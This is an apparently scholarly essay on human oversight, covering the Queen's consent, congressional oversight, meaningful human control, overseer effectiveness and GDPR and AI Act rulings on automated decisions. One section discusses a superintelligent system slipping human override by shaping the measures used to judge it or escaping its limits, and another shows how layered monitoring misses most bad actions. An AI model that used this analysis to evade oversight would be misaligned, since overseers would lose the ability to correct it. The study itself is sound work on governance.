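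In the 1973 case, the Queen's lawyers asked for the change, so officials weren't purely anticipating her wishes, but what they did next comes closer to that. According to The Conversation's *The Queen's Gambit*, they looked for ways to accommodate her before asking ministers for approval, and they showed no surprise at the request. In Scotland, officials almost certainly altered draft laws to secure her approval, according to a government memo that Carrell and Evans reported on in *Queen's secret influence on Scottish law revealed*. Scottish Legal News adds that officials made the changes before introducing the bills, so members of the Scottish Parliament would not have known. The memo mentions "concerns about Crown Consent", which could mean concerns that the Queen's lawyers had raised or ones that officials expected them to raise.

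The Queen could have caused a constitutional crisis by refusing consent on her own initiative, so it is puzzling that anyone would give way to that threat. One explanation is that the concession was small. Suppose that losing a bill would be a hundred times worse for a minister than adding an exemption for the Queen. He should then add the exemption if leaving it out would create more than a 1% chance of losing the bill. In the line game, the agent knows how much the holder of the power would lose by overriding him, so he can ignore a threat that isn't worth carrying out. A minister who can't be sure may make a small concession even if he thinks a veto is almost impossible.

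The officials may also have yielded for reasons unrelated to the veto. They may have felt they should simply do what the Queen asked, or her lawyers may have had a good argument. A later case, described in STV News' *Legislation amended after Queen's lawyers raised 'concerns'*, is similarly ambiguous. After her lawyers raised concerns about a Scottish bill on heat networks, an amendment prevented the compulsory purchase of her land without her approval. The Palace said that the consent process did not alter the content of any legislation. We could better judge the veto's effect if we knew how often other large landowners, who have no veto, win similar exemptions by writing to ministers.

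### Telling anticipation from agreement and neglect

The simplest way to find out whether agents are anticipating an overseer is to ask them. Vanderbilt University's *Restructuring congressional oversight would bring more influence to Congress* (2014) describes a survey of nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus, which found that the more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence Congress had over its policy relative to the president. This is a reason not to treat the amount of supervision as a measure of control. But agents don't always know what influences them. Crowe was well placed to judge the public's effect on the Foreign Office, and if Friedrich was right, he overlooked most of it.

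A better approach is to change something and see what the agent does. Suppose four agents have each chosen 6, each has an overseer who wants 4, and none has ever been overridden. The first wants 10 but holds back because he knows his overseer would step in at a cost of 2. The second has the same kind of overseer but wants 6 anyway. The third wants 10 and believes his overseer would step in at that cost, but she has stopped checking. The fourth wants 6 and knows his overseer has stopped checking.

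Three tests are possible. The overseer can announce that she now wants a different number. Someone can take away her power and tell the agent that it is gone. Or someone can submit a 9 under the agent's name, without warning the overseer, and see whether she stops it.

| Agent | She now wants 5 | She now wants 2 | Her power is gone | A planted 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 10, overseer ready to act | 7 | 4 | 10 | Overridden |
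| Wants 6, overseer ready to act | 6 | 4 | 6 | Overridden |
| Wants 10, overseer has secretly stopped checking | 7 | 4 | 10 | Stands |
| Wants 6, overseer has openly stopped checking | 6 | 6 | 6 | Stands |

No single test distinguishes all four agents, but the last two do together. Removing the power shows whether it was influencing the agent, and planting a deviation shows whether the overseer would have corrected him. Changing what she wants is less informative. If she becomes more lenient, only the agents who were holding back will change their conduct. If she becomes stricter, an agent who used to agree with her may start to anticipate her, so a change in his conduct doesn't show that he was anticipating her before.

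Outside a game, people can rarely run these tests cleanly. The FTC's overseers changed their minds, but the commission had cases in progress that it couldn't easily drop. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's legislative vetoes over agencies' decisions were unconstitutional. The ruling might have revealed the vetoes' effect, but Congress went on using them, as McCubbins notes. Even when a power does disappear, an agent may keep to his old conduct for years out of habit, so a test that ends too early will make it look as if the power had no effect.

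Researchers can also study deviations that agents commit on their own. *Congress in the Administrative State* uses a dataset of more than 14,000 agency "infractions", meaning actions that a committee might have held hearings about. Hearings were most likely when the views of Congress, the committee and the agency made a threat of new legislation credible. The dataset is much more informative than a count of hearings because it includes the occasions when Congress could have objected and didn't. But it can't include infractions that agencies decided not to commit, so it is better evidence that Congress corrects agencies than that agencies anticipate its objections. The finding about hearings also suggests that researchers who plant a deviation should repeat it under different political conditions, since Congress might stop it one year and allow it the next.

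## What must people be able to do for an unused override of an automated system to count as control?

An overseer may let a planted error through because she wasn't looking, thought it looked fine, didn't want to cause a delay, or pressed the button too late. Which of these matters most depends partly on her role. People supervise automated systems in roughly three ways: they approve each action before it happens, they watch the system run and step in when needed, or they set its goals and limits beforehand and let it work within them.

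### Gates and switches

Engineers usually describe someone who approves each action as "in the loop" and someone who watches as "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think these terms obscure the important difference, which is what happens if the person does nothing. If the system can't act without her, she is a gate and helps produce the decision. If it acts by default and she can only stop or change the result, she is a switch and her role is corrective.

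Requiring a person's approval and giving her a chance to veto have opposite results when she can't respond, yet an influential scale of automation treats the change from one to the other as just another small step. At the scale's fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if she approves, so if she faints at her desk, it does nothing. At the sixth, it acts unless she vetoes within a limited time, so if she faints, every action goes ahead.

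A power to stop an action can look like a requirement to approve it. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a scenario in which a drone asks its operators to authorise a strike on a vehicle that will soon enter a residential area. One operator is still deliberating when the drone, which has received neither a yes nor a no, fires with a second to spare and kills six noncombatants. The operators had been asked for approval, but their silence had the same effect as a yes.

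Pettit's editor is a gate if nothing is printed without her approval. Another paper might print every story unless its editor pulls it by six o'clock. If both editors read everything and would correct the same faults, they have the same virtual control. They differ only when they are absent, because the first paper then prints nothing while the second prints every story, including any that are libellous. A gate therefore protects readers when the editor is absent, but not when she approves every story regardless of its faults.

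Baum and Laux also consider a person who watches the system and deliberately doesn't step in. If the system doesn't need her endorsement, they say, her watching makes no causal difference to that particular output. But it certifies the output and means she would have stopped a defective one. This is almost exactly Pettit's account of the editor who changes nothing, though they don't mention him.

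Some people who review an automated system's output also make the decision themselves. A judge who reads a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, and then works out the sentence herself, has active control of the sentence. If she only approved or rejected a sentence that the computer proposed, she would have virtual control at most.

Control also depends on when a person can intervene. Someone who reads the logs every Friday can adjust what the system does next week, but she can stop Tuesday's decisions only if the system holds them until she has read them. In Baum and Laux's view, people who set limits in advance have a corrective role only if they can revise those limits after seeing how the system behaves. Otherwise they have only designed the system, like a public that chooses a jury by lot and can never change the procedure.

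| What the person does | If she does nothing | What she controls if she is attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Nothing happens | Whether this action meets her standard |
| Watches and can step in in time | The action goes ahead | Whether this action meets her standard |
| Reads the record afterwards | The action has already happened | Later actions of the same kind |
| Sets limits and can revise them | The system acts within the old limits | The range of later actions |
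| Sets limits once and for all | The system acts within them | Nothing further |

The same person can have several of these jobs. Baum and Laux describe a car that prompts the driver to confirm each lane change, picks routes she can overrule, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She has no virtual control over the emergency stop as it happens, but if she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, she has some control over when the car makes such stops.

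Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead distinguish control from oversight. In their account, control prevents failures before or during a system's operation, through technical limits or the people running it. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the policy level, and it detects failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to prevent future ones. A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment, and oversight when it reverses one the next day.

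The line between oversight and control is hardest to draw for the person at the screen, because Manheim and Homewood also recognise an "active" kind of oversight in which people watch in real time. They say oversight can prevent failures only if it can trigger control. Someone who can watch a system but can do no more than file a complaint oversees it without controlling it.

### Control without an override

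A system might stay under human control even if nobody can stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend this possibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with an account they developed for autonomous weapons and then extended to self-driving cars. They start from guidance control, which requires that an action come from the agent's own mechanism and that this mechanism respond to reasons. They treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and ask whether the people and the machine together meet these requirements.

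Their "tracking" condition adapts the requirement to respond to reasons. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would act differently if either were different. One image classifier failed this condition even though it seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well. Most of the photographs of wolves had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

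Their "tracing" condition adapts the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even though everyone means well, the system fails the condition because no one person understands both things.

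On this view, an override isn't sufficient for control. A person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop, but she may have too little information to respond to any reason not to press it. She may also be able to stop one part of a process but not the part that matters morally.

An override is also not necessary for control. Peter Asaro argues that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being nearby or acting at the last moment. But they doubt that present procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, a weapon's accuracy and its software's resistance to tampering.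 They also think that current weapons can't track the reasons that the laws of war require. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) is stricter, and would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop while allowing some that a person can override.

Responsibility can also be traced to a moment before the override became useless. Pilots normally defer to an airliner's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, although they can overrule it. Van den Hoven holds that a pilot should find out beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips this check and then can't prevent a collision, he may be responsible because he skipped it. If he made the check but couldn't prevent the collision because of an engineer's failure, the engineer may be responsible.

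The main dispute about this account is over which reasons a system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and the blame is clearly hers. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action. It adds that tracking can help settle who is responsible only if these reasons can apply to one person without applying to everyone, presumably because a system that tracked reasons everybody shared would not single anyone out. But many consequentialists think that everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome, so they would have to reject the framework.

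The 2018 paper answers the worry about bad reasons by treating meaningful human control as necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be good. It deliberately leaves open whose reasons count and expects designers to decide case by case. An automated car, for example, should follow society's traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not its driver's personal interpretation of them. This account of control seems right, since wicked people can control things too. The drawback is that two people who agree about everything a weapon does may still disagree about whether it is under control, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

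Meaningful human control also differs from virtual control in what keeps the system's conduct acceptable. If a system tracks the right reasons and nobody can stop it, the only safeguard is the system itself. An override protects people when the tracking fails, as it would if the classifier were shown a husky in the snow. If nobody can step in then, nobody has virtual control over the result, even if earlier results were good.

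### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

*Causal power* means that a person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If the stop button is broken, or her organisation ignores her by default, she has only a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option is still real. For example, she could halt a production line for fun, even though doing so would be foolish.

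*Epistemic access* means that the person who holds the override understands the situation well enough to see the risk and know what would reduce it. She needn't know everything about the system.

*Self-control* means that a person can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept may lack it, and so may someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on.

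An overseer has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests proper weight. A racist who supervises a university admissions system might meet the other three conditions and still use her position to reject applicants the system ranked fairly. An overseer with ordinary motives might also fail this condition, for instance by letting a doubtful decision stand to avoid writing a report.

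Sterz and colleagues say they mean self-control in the sense of guidance control, but the ability to decide on *any* course of action sounds more like regulative control. An overseer needs regulative control, the stronger kind, because if she could only let the system run, she would have no override, however good her reasons for letting it run.

They also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Their definition requires the *power* to affect a result, and an overseer can have that power without using it. This correctly makes an editor responsible for a libel she knowingly passes, but it also seems to make Black responsible for Jones's vote, which is harder to accept.

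Later authors have mostly kept the four conditions and made them more practical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from research on job design. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, led to a larger revision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, or decide to do nothing. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if she is able to act and some available action would address the risk. Being able to act includes having the authority,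 skill and willingness to do so, though willingness was part of a separate condition in 2024.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Like Barry's decisiveness, this measure makes an overseer look weak if her system rarely goes wrong, unless it also counts harm she would have prevented if the system had been worse.

### How many bad actions would the overseers stop?

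An overseer stops a bad action only if she gets through every step of the loop, so small failures add up quickly. Suppose a system's overseers look at a random 20% of its actions. They recognise 60% of the bad ones they see, are willing to stop 90% of those they recognise, and act in time in 80% of those cases. The share of all bad actions that they stop is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.0864

Out of 1,000 bad actions, the overseers see 200, recognise 120, are willing to stop 108 and manage to stop about 86. The other 914 or so go ahead, even though the success rates at most steps seem respectable. The next table shows what would happen if the overseers did one step perfectly and the others as before.

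| What they do perfectly | Bad actions they stop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.6% |
| Look at every action | 43.2% |
| Recognise every bad action they see | 14.4% |
| Stay willing to stop every one they recognise | 9.6% |
| Act in time whenever they are willing | 10.8% |

A faster stop button would help very little here, because the overseers never look at four-fifths of the bad actions. Looking at every action would give them five times as much to read, and if they then recognised only 12% of the bad actions instead of 60%, they would still stop only 8.6% of them.

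Overseers might do better by choosing which actions to check. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that overseers may check every output or only a sample, and that the law sometimes requires a check only when an affected person asks for one. Suppose software picks out the riskiest 20% of actions, and these include 70% of the bad ones. The overseers would then stop about 30% of bad actions without reading any more than before. They would never see the bad actions the software missed.

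If one action in a hundred is bad, the original overseers will step in only about 9 times in 10,000 actions and let about 91 bad actions through. Their low rate of intervention therefore doesn't show that the system is good.

Pettit says that control must be generally reliable, and overseers who stop 8.6% of bad actions fall far short of that. They may still have some control over a fault that keeps recurring. To fix it, they need to see it once, recognise it and be willing to act, and they needn't be in time to stop that particular instance. Their chance of doing this is 10.8% each time, so over 20 occurrences the probability of doing it at least once is

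1 − 0.892^20 ≈ 0.90

This assumes that each occurrence gives them an independent chance to notice the fault, but a fault that looks fine the first time will probably look fine the twentieth time too. It also assumes that somebody can change the system afterwards and that people can tolerate up to 20 instances of the fault. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct an automated report on one patient's brain scan, while a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients and a committee decides which patients the software may be used for. If an error kills the first patient it affects, the safety officer and committee will be too late to save her.

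Extra overseers in the same layer may help less than they appear to. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would feel clearly responsible. Two people who each recognise 60% of the bad actions they see will together recognise 84% if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same ones.

### When the system is far more capable than its overseers

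Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a wide enough gap in capability between people and an automated system would leave people with an override in name only. Rost imagines a superintelligent system with authority over one area of public life, under a constitution that lets human institutions suspend or dissolve it. The power to override an official works partly because the people who hold it can judge what the official has done. For example, legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its governor with help from their own economists, and change its mandate. If people could not follow the system's reasoning, they would lose this ability to judge, even though they would still have the constitutional power to suspend or dissolve the system.

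According to Rost, several safeguards would fail together if nobody could independently evaluate the system, because its overseers couldn't make sense of its disclosures, assess its answers or tell when to impose a penalty. By contrast, a secretive central bank may still have to answer to a committee that can remove its governor, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. Without independent evaluation, the share of bad actions that people recognise in the calculation above would fall towards zero, and improving the other steps would hardly help. Adding overseers wouldn't help much either, since they would probably miss the same things.

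People don't always need to follow an agent's reasoning to judge the result. Someone who knows nothing about locks can tell whether a locksmith has fixed her door. Rost accepts this and suggests restricting a system whose reasoning people can't follow to areas where they can assess outcomes. But a very capable system might shape the measures people use to judge it, or change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. Software already has a milder version of this problem. Manheim and Homewood point out that even the developers of a complex program often don't understand the effects of a change to its code. Developers can test the change, or sometimes prove that it has certain properties, but they would learn little from watching a language model write it in real time.

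If the system's reasoning is opaque only because people lack the tools to read it, better tools could restore the override. Rost thinks tools would not be enough if even someone who could see all of the reasoning could not understand it, and expects this of a superintelligence. It is hard to know in advance which problem people would face. They might also be able to check a summary or a single step without understanding all of the reasoning, which would be enough for some decisions.

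People could also have several systems with different goals check one another, much as Pettit's citizens rely on inspectors. They would still need to know when one had stopped checking the others. Systems trained in similar ways might also share the fault that people were relying on one of them to report.

None of these answers helps if the system can prevent people from stopping it. If the system needs an overseer's permission to act, she can keep it from doing anything by refusing every request, even if she understands none of them. That gives her control over whether it acts, but not over how well, and only as long as it can't act without her permission. Rost considers ways to ensure that it can't. The system might want to accept correction, engineers might build limits that no amount of intelligence could get around, or the system might lack the ability to escape. But a system that lacked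 this ability wouldn't be as capable as the argument assumes, and nobody has demonstrated limits that would hold against a system that capable. If people rely on the system's willingness, they are like the editor whose reporter accepts her corrections only out of courtesy.

### When the system holds the override

The same tests apply to a system that can override people. A car with automatic emergency brakes monitors the road while the driver drives and stops if she is about to hit something. In Baum and Laux's terms, the car is the switch. If its sensors and brakes are reliable, it meets Pettit's requirements for virtual control over whether she hits the car in front, even if it never has to brake, but it has no control over where she goes. Nobody would hold the brakes morally responsible for a crash, so on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, responsibility has to trace back to someone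 who designed, sold or used them.

Whether the brakes make the driver less free is a separate question. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already subject people to domination in Pettit's sense. Hamilton also reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. But Sparks and Jayaram add that an algorithm may transmit the will of the people who made it, so a bank's customers need some way to challenge its automated loan decisions. Similarly, the driver would have reason to worry about a manufacturer that could reset her brakes remotely whenever it liked.

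If a driver can switch off her car's automatic brakes before she sets out, she is like the drinker who gave a friend the key to his cabinet. The brakes may overrule her on the road, but on terms she can change. Rost's superintelligent authority would be different even if it were entirely benevolent and never interfered with anyone. If a system pursued aims of its own, we could no longer deny that it dominated people on the grounds that it had no will. And if people couldn't practically dissolve it, they would depend on its continuing to treat them well.

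## When does the law accept a rarely used human veto as real?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. When a bank's computer recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks "confirm", the bank avoids these restrictions if the employee counts as having taken the decision.

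The idea is older than the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

A company could easily escape such a rule by giving someone a veto and expecting her never to use it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 with guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful. As Rijo explains, the authorities consider Article 22 to still apply when a reviewer rubber-stamps every score. But a careful reviewer of a very good system might also approve every score, so courts and regulators need some way to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping.

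### The lender who almost always follows the score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

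In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. They also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless an exception applied.

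The bank's staff presumably could have lent to someone with a low score. But the judges found that the scoring was itself an earlier decision, in which the staff had no part, so any discretion the staff had over the loan could not take the scoring outside Article 22. The judges didn't deny that the staff had such discretion, or rule that the bank's own refusal was solely automated.

According to a 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that follows it but not when it goes to a bank that gives it little weight, even though SCHUFA has done the same thing both times.

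A high refusal rate is also weaker evidence of reliance on a credit score than it seems. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 applicants with low scores and refuse 97 of them. One looks at little besides the score. The other examines each applicant's income and debts, and usually finds that whatever lowered the score is a good reason to refuse. Only the first officer draws strongly on the score. Hiding the scores would show the difference, because the second officer would still refuse about 97 applicants, while the first would have little basis for a decision. The CJEU did not need this test, because the Wiesbaden court had already assumed in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score.

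In a separate case in February 2025, which Rijo describes, the CJEU limited organisations' use of trade secrecy to refuse an explanation. They must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must put any claim of trade secrecy before a regulator or court.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber could point to human reviewers. It had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers asked for the data behind the decisions. Uber replied that software only signalled possible fraud and that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand.

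The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and decided what to do based on that conversation. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes from the ruling that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also reports that the court found for three drivers but thought a fourth had too little evidence.

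This was one of three rulings that the court gave on 4 April 2023 about Uber and another ride service, Ola. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the drivers won the right to most of the information they had asked for. But in October a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

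Uber lost because it couldn't show that the reviewers in Kraków had done anything that mattered, not because the court found that they never read the files. Putting the burden of proof on Uber seems reasonable, since the company had the records and the drivers couldn't see what happened in Kraków. But it means a careful reviewer who agrees with the software and writes nothing down could look just like one who does nothing.

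In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL, the Dutch authority had concluded that there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The fine doesn't cover permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber had said its risk team reviewed, so we can learn little from it about when a reviewer's involvement is real.

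Uber disputes the finding. In Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, the company says that its policies include human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that no court has given a final ruling.

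Uber also says that drivers could dispute a suspension. But if software suspends a driver on Monday and a reviewer reinstates him on Thursday, he has already lost three days' income. The reviewer can affect how long the suspension lasts, but not whether it begins. The GDPR treats the chance to contest a decision afterwards as one of the safeguards for the automated decisions it permits, so offering that chance doesn't make the decision a human one.

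Another case, a collective action brought in 2026, may test decisions that people could hardly review one at a time. WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, argues that Uber also violates Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses the driver.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. These provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

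Whether a rarely used veto counts as real now matters less in Britain than in the EU, because British organisations may generally take significant decisions by computer alone unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers can either involve people meaningfully or automate the decision and apply these safeguards.

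The ICO explained its reading of the new test in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published for consultation on 31 March. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the computer's output and be able to challenge or override it. A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

The ICO's earlier guidance dealt more directly with overseers who seldom disagree. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that organisations should monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may treat those reviewers' decisions as solely automated. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. This is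 sensible, because an employee who would lose her bonus for every override has no real authority to override.

Many employers seem to fail the test without realising it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported human decisions. The ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved and the software was in effect deciding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, fears that the guidance leaves a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on a computer's conclusion. The ICO's rule against rubber-stamping should close the loophole on paper, but this is harder in practice because employers judge for themselves whether their staff are meaningfully involved, and job applicants can't see whether anyone read their forms.

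The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore seems not to count as entirely automated if an officer has this opportunity, even if she never uses it and reads nothing. Pettit, by contrast, would say that an editor who has stopped reading has lost control of the text.

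### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 applies to decisions about people, whatever technology produces them. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead regulates certain AI systems as products. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, managing workers and assessing credit. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

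- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

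Another article requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues thought an effective overseer needs, though perhaps not good intentions. The duty about over-reliance is the hardest to assess, because people can know that they tend to trust a computer too much and still do it.

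Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use an override, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each result. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for some police, border and asylum work.

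These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for many systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first.

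A bank could comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22. Its credit software might have a stop button, clear displays and a trained member of staff who could reverse any refusal, yet every refusal might go out before she looks at it. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* helps to explain this by distinguishing laws that treat the human overseer as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as an input to a supply chain. Article 22 fits the first group and Article 14 the second. Goldenfein also argues that managers use these rules to balance compliance, efficiency and liability, which fits the ICO's advice that employers may choose whether to involve people at all.

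### The overseer who agrees 99% of the time

Suppose a reviewer reads the file for each of 1,000 recommendations, overrides ten, and accepts the rest because she thinks they are right. The tests would treat her differently.

| Test | How often people intervene | Their authority and competence | How they reach decisions | The reviewer who agrees 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | Evidence of reliance on the score | Not considered | Central: does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Passes if she would mostly decide the same way without the score |
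| Uber ruling | Examples and figures can help | Relevant | Central: was the review more than symbolic? | Passes if the company can show what she did |
| UK Act, as the ICO reads it | Routine agreement is a warning sign | Required | Central: did she genuinely assess the output? | Passes if she can demonstrate her assessment |
| UK intelligence services | Irrelevant | She needs only an opportunity to affect the decision | Irrelevant | Passes, even if she had read nothing |
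| AI Act, Article 14 | Irrelevant | Required, together with Article 26 | Covered only through what the design enables her to do | The system complies if its design enables her to oversee it |

In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU attached importance to how often a low score leads to a refusal, which can't be worked out from her 99% rate of agreement alone. Suppose the system recommends refusing 100 of the 1,000 applicants because of low scores and lending to the other 900. The bank refuses 90% of the low scorers if all ten of her overrides give loans to people with low scores, but 100% if all ten refuse loans to people with high scores. The court didn't say what percentage counts as "almost all".

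In a dispute like Uber's, the ten overrides would help her employer because they are examples of decisions she changed. An employer whose system had made no mistakes would have no overrides to cite and would need other evidence, such as the reviewer's notes on the files or records of her conversations with the people affected.

A company could also game a count of overrides by telling its reviewers to reverse one decision in fifty at random. The ICO's approach is better because it treats frequent agreement as a reason to look more closely, without assuming that the reviewer has done anything wrong. An investigator could then check how long the reviewer spends on each file. If she approves 400 in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to check a date of birth but hardly enough to investigate an accusation of fraud.

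## Do people who seldom intervene keep the ability to do so?

A reviewer may read every file carefully in her first month and skim them by her second year, after the computer has been right in hundreds of them. She still has the authority to reverse any decision, and her record of interventions may look much the same as before. But she may have stopped noticing errors, lost the skill to judge the ones she notices, or decided that reporting them isn't worth the trouble.

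### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" when people check a system less because it seldom fails. "Automation bias" is the tendency to go along with a system despite available evidence that it is wrong, and it can affect even people who do check. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when someone acts on a mistaken recommendation.

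*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor for rare signals are more likely to miss one as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which airline pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. In some scenarios the error rate was around 55%, even though the pilots had the information to catch the mistake.

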